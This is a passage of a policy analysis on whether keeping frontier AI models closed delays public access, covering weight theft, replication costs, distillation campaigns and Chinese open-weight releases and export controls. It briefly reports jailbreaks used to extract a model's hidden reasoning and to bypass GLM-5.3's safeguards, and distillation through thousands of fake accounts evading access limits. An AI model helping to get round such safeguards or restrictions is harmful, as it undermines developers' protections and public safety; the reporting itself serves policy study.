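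A government that secretly steals a model's weights can therefore end America's lead over its own country without giving anyone else the model. A hospital would then face a new threat from that government's hackers, but not from an ordinary criminal gang.

A state that steals a model could fail to keep it secret. America's National Security Agency built a hacking tool and kept it secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it in 2017. Attackers soon used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files for ransom and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by the count RAND cites. After a state steals a model, the public's protection depends partly on that state's security, which the original developer can't improve.

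A government could also pass the stolen model to its own companies, which might learn from it and publish a strong model under their own name. The original weights would stay secret, but the theft would have shortened the wait for an open-weight equivalent. Outsiders might not be able to tell this from honest progress. A government might also publish the stolen weights deliberately, for example to ruin a foreign company that makes its money by selling access to the model. Both seem less likely than a government using the model in secret, but there is no clear precedent.

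Anthropic relied on a similar distinction in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable for a spy, who would probably keep the weights secret. It is weaker for a skilled employee with a grudge or a cause, who could make the weights available to everyone by posting them online.

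### What better security gains

The people most likely to publish stolen weights are activists, employees with a grievance, and criminals whose ransom demand has failed. SL3 should stop most of them, but they can be effective. Ladish cites Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from Nvidia in 2022 by tricking people, without advanced tools. If the leading companies are at about SL3, the most useful way to spend money on preventing public leaks is to keep them there as criminals get better tools, and to bring the companies that are behind up to the same level.

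The gain from that depends on how long a company hopes to keep the model from the public. Suppose a leading model has a 2 per cent chance of leaking publicly in any four months, and a foreign company will publish an equivalent after four months. A leak would come two months before that release on average, so perfect security would lengthen the average delay by only about a day. But over five years, the chance of a leak would grow to 26 per cent. Today's security may therefore be good enough for a short delay, though it would be inadequate for the lasting restriction that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

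The most expensive measures, at SL4 and SL5, mainly protect a lead over other states, and for most models that lead is short. If Chinese companies are four months behind, stealing one model gains China about four months, and it has to steal the next one to stay level. A theft would matter far more if the model could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to build better models and might never need to steal again. Thiergart and colleagues list protecting a company that is approaching that point as a primary use for SL5.

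Protecting the weights alone would not preserve such a lead. A new training method may take only a few lines of code, which an employee can remember and take elsewhere despite any limit on outgoing data. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart called these secrets much harder to protect than weights. A rival that learns how the best models are trained may gain more than one that steals a single model, because it can also use the method to train later models.

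Thiergart also thinks security would still matter if China had caught up and published most of its models. China would then have little reason to steal American weights, but it might want to sabotage an American training run, perhaps so subtly that the company noticed only that its models were disappointing. If AI was by then speeding up AI research, a delay of weeks could be impossible to make up. SL5's isolated networks, vetted staff and checked equipment would help against sabotage as well as theft. A government competing with China therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for SL5 than a company that only wants to give software makers a four-month head start over criminals.

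## How quickly others can recreate a capability

A rival that can't steal a model's weights can train its own model to do the same things. A company with nearly as much money and computing power as the leader usually needs only months. A small group has to wait for the cost to fall, and estimates of how fast it falls differ so much that the wait could be anywhere from two years to more than eight.

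### Why the cost falls

Training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to chips that do more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms that need less arithmetic to reach the same result.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chips have improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Algorithms have probably improved faster, with help from better training data. Developers trained early language models on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter web pages heavily, pay experts to write examples and add text produced by other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

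A follower can also avoid some of the first developer's spending by reading published methods, hiring people who worked on the original and skipping experiments that failed for the leader. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

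A simple formula describes the fall in cost:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

If a capability first costs C0 and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, recreating it after t years costs C0/r^t. Suppose a capability first costs $1 billion. After three years, it costs about $37 million if r is 3, and $1 million if r is 10, which a university department might be able to raise.

Costs fall much less over a few months. After four months, the same capability would still cost about $690 million at r = 3 and $460 million at r = 10. Falling costs alone therefore can't explain why open-weight models have followed the leaders so closely. The companies that publish them must already have large budgets or have found shortcuts.

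### How fast it falls

In the best-known study, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year among models from 2012 to 2023. Studies of newer models mostly give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models' results from many tests on one scale, estimates a sixfold fall each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models from 2023 to 2025, and predicted about 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold.

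| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Likely range | Cost of a $1 billion capability after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | The first stage of training | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | $37 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly the first stage | 6 | 2 to 50 | $4.6 million |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 | $1 million |
| MIRI | All training | 20 | 2 to 200 | $125,000 |

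The four estimates are less independent than they look, because Anson Ho worked on the first three. They also leave out the falling cost of chips. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate by 1.49 to include the yearly gain in chips gives an r of about 15, with a range from 3 to 75. At 15, the cost of a $1 billion capability falls to $100,000 in about three and a half years. That drop takes just over two years if r is 75 and almost eight and a half if r is 3.

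The ranges are wide because the data are poor. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing power, and draw a line through them. Often only a few models qualify, and companies rarely say how much computing power they used. With so few models, a single pair can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the computing power. If that rate held for a year, the computing power needed would fall by an implausible factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

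The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho's version assumed that every company had equally good methods on any given date, which is false. Ho acknowledges that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. Both methods also rely on benchmarks, so their estimates may include gains on test questions that don't carry over to real work.

There is firmer evidence that training efficiency improves at least a few-fold each year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. From the difference, Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improves by a factor of two to five a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, two to six, citing a 2024 study.

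Small groups may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power to match the transformer in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from leaders applying a few good designs at ever larger scale, which someone with a small budget can't do.

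Epoch AI estimates that this study implies a yearly factor of 2.23. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion would cost $90 million three years later. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the result depends on extending the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. The study also didn't test improvements in data or in the later stages of training.

The rate could also change if AI systems take over more of AI research. Tadepalli (2026) models this scenario in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In 49 per cent of the simulations, progress kept accelerating even without more chips or human researchers. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency gains, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten. If AI research accelerates in this way, r will rise, though the leading companies will probably have the new methods first.

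*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on the size of training runs would have to keep tightening as dangerous models needed less computing power. This supports Toner's argument against lasting restriction. But if the slowest estimates are right, governments would have most of a decade before a small group could afford the training.

### More followers and stronger leaders

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance each year. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leader, gets better performance for the same money.

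Suppose r is 10 and a company spends $1 billion to reach a new capability. Another company with $10 million can reach it two years later, and a group with $100,000 can reach it after four. After those four years, another $1 billion buys the first company as much as $10 trillion would have bought at the start. Leading companies have also been raising their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has been growing by a factor of 3.5 each year.

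Because of the access effect, keeping any one model closed withholds its capabilities only for a limited time, however secure its weights are. Because of the performance effect, the biggest developers will usually also be the first to reach the next dangerous capability. They can then decide again whether to hold the model back, and can use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

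This advantage helps defenders only if a better model gives better protection. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, where extra ability stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders could improve little further and everyone else caught up. Making a known virus could have a similar ceiling, since a better model would add little once one can guide a novice through every step.

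In a brief, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) expects something similar for AI in general. It argues that each additional dollar of training buys a smaller improvement, so "meek" models with modest budgets gradually approach the best ones. If so, the performance effect will fade and leaders will have less to hold back. There is little sign of this convergence at the frontier yet. On Epoch AI's index, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

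Some dangerous capabilities may need little computing power from the start. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-3, which came out in the same year. Specialised tools like it could help someone develop a biological weapon, and holding back only the largest general models would not restrict them.

A leader can slow the access effect by keeping its methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, and otherwise through leaks or independent rediscovery. But open-weight developers publish many of their own methods, so once one of them works out how a leading model does something, everyone else may learn it too.

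### Past replications

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared misuse. That August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication. They estimated that replicating the model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing power. OpenAI had already explained how the model worked, so they didn't have to invent much. OpenAI released the original in November.

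GPT-3 stayed ahead for longer. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and the computing power to train it would have cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices. Meta offered researchers the weights of a comparable model, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and concluded that the main obstacle had been access to computing power, followed by expertise. Also in 2022, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the original price. That works out to the price falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year, close to Ho's estimate for the period.

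OpenAI's o1 used a new method that others had to work out. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1 130 days later. R1 came close to o1 on some tests but was well behind on others. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Even at MIRI's fastest rate, 60-fold a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls only about fourfold in 130 days. If the guess about o1 is roughly right, DeepSeek must have had some other advantage, such as unusually good engineering or lessons from OpenAI's model.

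DeepSeek built R1 from another of its models, V3. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, so another company starting from nothing couldn't expect to produce R1 for that amount.

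People have copied specialised systems quickly too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. The waits in these four cases ranged from about four months to two years, with no steady trend. The longest was for GPT-3, which came out when few organisations had enough computing power to recreate it. Many companies have enough now, so a capability that depends on one new idea may spread faster than GPT-3 did.

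Recreating a capability still takes at least some time and computing power. Epoch AI points out that even a company that perfectly understood a new model on release day would have to train its own, which might take three months. It would also need time to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI), two Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for extensive experiments.

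### Learning from the leader's answers

A rival that uses distillation might write a million programming tasks, send them to Claude and record the answers. It then trains its own model to predict those answers word by word. If the rival can also record the reasoning that led to each answer, its model can learn how to approach similar problems. Companies legitimately distill their own models, for example to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

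In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running distillation campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error.

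Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. In a letter to two senators, it described 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

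OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, Semafor reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

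The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the dispute in June. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

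China's government replied more fully after American security agencies accused six companies in September. A spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts and broke the terms of service.

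Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if open-weight models depend on distillation, closed companies are paying for part of their competitors' development. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that other researchers have questioned the accusations of distillation on grounds of timing and technical effectiveness.

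### How much distillation helps

There appears to be no good public estimate of how many months distillation cuts from the lag. The closest figure from Epoch AI is a tentative guess that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. A distilled model can therefore be much smaller than the original and keep most of its ability, but a very small one loses most of it.

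The formula can convert a saving in computing power into time. Suppose distillation cuts the computing power a company needs to a third. Without distillation, the company would have to wait for efficiency to improve threefold to get the same result on the same budget. That takes nearly six months if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and a little over four months if it improves 20-fold. The whole lag is about this long in many measurements, so losing access to distillation could roughly double it if the company had no alternative. In practice, the company could spend more, hire experts to write examples or learn from a different model.

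Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns involved 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, the researchers who built the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and doubts that distillation is crucial for any of the three companies.

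Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and expects that cutting Chinese developers off from distillation would not slow them much. Training on another model's answers gives a model a good start, but the biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and the developer trains the model on its successful attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it developed R1. It also trained a version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any example reasoning, although this was less efficient and the results were somewhat rough.

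Beren also argues that American companies do something similar when they pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, but its developers prefer to learn from American models because it is much cheaper. Losing access would therefore raise their costs more than it would limit what they could eventually do. Beren works for Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has both experience with the practice and a stake in it.

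Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, thinks distillation has been losing importance as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he cites the timing of recent releases as further evidence. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out so soon after Fable 5 that Fable probably played no part in training them. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher, and developers can increasingly learn from open-weight models, which they can run without anyone's permission.

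Distillation probably helps most when a capability is new. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Lambert gives the example of a difficult physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A rival could use a leading model's answers to get its own model started, then improve it with reinforcement learning. Dangerous capabilities may also be new when a closed model first reaches them, so distillation could have a substantial effect on those even if Lambert's general scepticism is right.

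### Withholding access as well as weights

If distillation helps competitors catch up, a company that sells access to its best model shortens its own lead. It can limit this without withdrawing the model by checking customers more carefully, hiding the model's reasoning, or offering the model only inside its own products, where collecting millions of answers is harder. Google stopped showing the reasoning of its Gemini models, and Interconnects suspects that fear of distillation was the reason.

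Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to stop rivals from copying it. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and later accused DeepSeek of extracting it with a jailbreak. Interconnects argues that it's almost impossible to completely prevent distillation while a model is available through an API, because rivals can spread their requests over many accounts. It also predicts that no leading company will risk giving up its API soon, since so many customers depend on it.

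Holding a model back from the public is more effective, and Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Rivals could learn little from its answers until the public got Fable 5 in June. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months later, so it would have had time to train Kimi on Fable's answers, though this doesn't show that it did. If Moonshot depended on those answers, restricting access for two more months would have delayed Kimi by up to two months, but otherwise withholding them would have gained nothing.

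Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricting models such as Mythos would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily, and would hurt independent companies most because large technology companies have more data of their own. Moonshot, one of the independents, had the best open-weight model in December 2026. Even a temporary setback for Moonshot could therefore make the public wait longer, until another developer published a model as good as the one Moonshot would have released.

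Restricting access also has drawbacks that hiding weights doesn't. Defenders who aren't on the developer's list can't use the model either, and the developer loses the income from selling it. Restricting access stops helping once an open-weight model is equally capable, because rivals can then learn from that model instead.

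## Whether foreign developers will catch up and publish

A foreign developer can end an American company's lead by building an equally capable model, but the public gets the capability only if that developer also publishes the weights. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). If ByteDance trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos, the Chinese government could probably use it, but a criminal gang in another country could at most use ByteDance's online service, where ByteDance could monitor the gang's use and cut off its access.

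The case for futility depends on foreign developers both catching up and publishing their models. In 2026 Chinese companies did both, a few months behind the leaders. It is hard to stop them from catching up, but they can choose not to publish, and Beijing has begun building a system that could prevent them from publishing.

### Chinese models in government tests

Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, three Chinese start-ups, published most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, including DeepSeek's V4. The table lists four releases that British or American government institutes tested for hacking ability.

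| Model | Developer | First available | Weights published | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | 16 June | 16 June | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 27 July | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 14 August | Two weeks later | About four months behind the best American models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October | 4 November | Similar to Claude Mythos 5, from June |

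The first result comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which also rated the model's general ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, released six months earlier. CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly, and AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. The GLM-5.3 figure is CAISI's, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

In July, Chinese models still had a clear weakness in turning software flaws into attacks. UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

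GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview the following month. Anthropic tested both models on the same set of flaws, and GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes. In a separate test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous, but these figures also amount to an admission that a rival had nearly caught up. They support Lambert's view of GLM-5.3, at least for exploiting flaws that somebody has already found.

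Z.AI's page introducing *GLM-5.3* says that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Z.AI also says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected. A developer that intends to publish a model that is better at programming may therefore find that the model is also better at hacking.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. CAISI nevertheless rated it better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had evaluated. The cost of running the largest models, which Tse and colleagues regard as a barrier to misuse, gives less protection if a much smaller model is better at the dangerous task.

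The number of capable developers also matters, because one company that keeps publishing can undo the restraint of the others. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, but it noted that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind publishers in other countries, such as the French company Mistral. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026.

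### Chips and export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making them, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chinese AI founders describe the resulting shortage as severe. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. They add that China needs four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In 2025, America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion.

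AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how quickly Chinese companies would have advanced without the controls.

China lags by less than its shortage of computing power would suggest. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a Chinese company with a twentieth of an American rival's computing power, used in the same way, would need about 16 months to match the rival's model. Most measured lags are between three and seven months. One reason may be that Liang's 5 per cent is a national total, and a company with few customers can use a larger share of its chips for training. Distillation and published methods probably help as well.

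Even a small effect would help someone who wants delay, because foreign publication is currently the fastest way for closed capabilities to become publicly available.

Washington has loosened the controls in some ways and tightened them in others. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' use of restricted chips over the internet, which doesn't require importing them, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

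Neither change addresses what Chinese companies learn from using AI. *Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models spread quickly through Chinese factories and logistics networks, which then produce data for improving the models. Controls on training chips do little about this. The argument applies better to robots and manufacturing than to hacking or virology, because factory data would teach a model very little about either of those fields.

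The controls may also encourage publication, because a company short of chips struggles to serve millions of customers while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines. So the controls probably slow Chinese companies down while giving them a stronger reason to publish what they build. A government that eased the controls in the hope of more closed Chinese models would take a considerable risk, because the extra chips would also help Chinese companies catch up sooner.

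### Why Chinese companies publish

Z.AI kept its best model closed in 2024. It decided to publish after DeepSeek's R1 became famous worldwide, according to Li Zixuan, a Z.AI product director quoted by Cheung and Wang. Li saw that a company could win attention by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Publishing also helped Z.AI enter the American market, where customers distrust a Chinese company's online service but will run its model on their own servers.

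In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out that attention also helps start-ups attract investors and staff. He thinks these companies may still find a way to make money from open models but doesn't assume they will.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to want models published. Once a model's weights are public, Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to it. Banks, ministries and the military can run it offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that might cut them off. Cheap models also win China influence abroad. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Lawfare,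 an American publication on law and security, compares this with China's earlier export of subsidised telecoms equipment, which some countries found very hard to replace.

Publication is also less risky for Beijing than it might seem. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use China's largest models against it, and that the United States, which does, already has better ones. This argument is reasonable for rival governments but less reassuring about criminals, since GLM-5.3 is far smaller than Kimi K3 and a gang can rent a server for a few days.

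None of these motives is permanent. Alibaba can serve customers through its own large cloud business, and in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the reason was probably commercial. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, but it now wants a share of the revenue when other companies host them, as Moonshot already did. If Chinese start-ups grow large enough to serve their own customers, they may come to see free copies of their best models as competition, as Meta seems to have done.

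State support for China's open models could also weaken. Stanford HAI concludes that this support has contributed substantially to their success but is not guaranteed to continue.

### Openness and control in Beijing

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which carried the report, linked the talks partly to Chinese concern about American models such as Mythos. The officials also discussed treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security crime. They had not decided on any of these measures. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) says the measures might apply only to future models and might never take effect.

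Ten days later, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open ...", but he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI safe. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before and published the weights later that month, so the Commerce Ministry's talks evidently did not stop the release.

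Webster thinks Beijing wants openness as well as security and control, and has not decided how to balance them. Some commentators took Xi's speech as full support for open weights, but the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, and Xi's next point was about security and control.

In *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), CNAS also sees a tension between the two aims and expects it to grow as Chinese models approach the frontier. The Wire China (2026), which first published the article, suggested in its introduction that limits may now be necessary. CNAS warns that officials who set limits may set them in the wrong place, because nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities. If they permit a dangerous model, it will spread worldwide.

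Webster is less convinced that a more capable model will by itself lead to a clampdown. He goes through several possible triggers:

- Dissidents could use open models against the Communist Party. Webster doubts that this worries officials much, because people in China have to identify themselves to get online and the state watches the platforms that reach large audiences.
- Attackers could use the models to hack Chinese systems. This could tip the balance, but China was already vulnerable to foreign spies. What matters is whether a release helps someone who has the skill, the computing power and the motive to attack China, and who lacked only a better model.
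- Someone could use a model to help make a new pathogen. Even a laboratory demonstration might alarm China's leaders, but they could respond by requiring safer training data or better refusals instead of banning publication.

Webster also thinks that being behind makes Beijing more relaxed. If advanced AI has an unexpected danger, the Americans will probably run into it first, and Chinese officials can then block the next release. That works for dangers that show up quickly, but it would fail if criminals needed several months to learn how to use a new ability, because by then a Chinese company might already have published a model that has it.

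Later events support parts of both analyses. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 less than two weeks after Webster's article appeared, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Beijing stopped neither release, so capabilities close to Mythos's were not enough to trigger a ban, but the government did start writing rules.

### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. The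 Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent loss of control and "improper proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

Under the draft, the controls don't apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API or an app, because they aren't importing the technology. But a company needs permission to send a restricted model abroad to run on foreign machines. American companies make the same distinction when they sell access to a model but keep the weights.

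Open-weight releases get favourable treatment for now. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, and the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for publishing models and licensing them overseas. It concludes that Beijing wants to control how its AI spreads, not necessarily to stop it. A later CNAS commentary described a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights.

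Both readings fit the draft. As written, it would probably block few releases, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. But officials would learn from registration which models companies intend to publish, and they could later make the automatic licence discretionary. It is also unclear how the restriction on finding software flaws would apply to a general model that is good at finding them. The draft doesn't name GLM-5.3. Public comments closed on 15 November.

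Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter rules. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of ordinary open models would only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers could not normally publish technology that bears directly on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems, which would almost certainly rule out publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

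Z.AI has already shown some restraint. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and it offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen took this as a sign that Chinese companies are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, while failing against protected Claude models. Two weeks is also very little time for a hospital or a water company to install fixes.

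### The debate in Washington

By July 2026, Cheung and Wang write, discussion in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels showing where a model comes from. Some of the pressure came from suspicion that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the companies that signed the open letter against restrictions rejected that charge and wanted the government to address unlawful copying through narrower laws, without treating all distillation as theft.

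The government had no existing law ready to use. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before it was due to take effect. In August 2026, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

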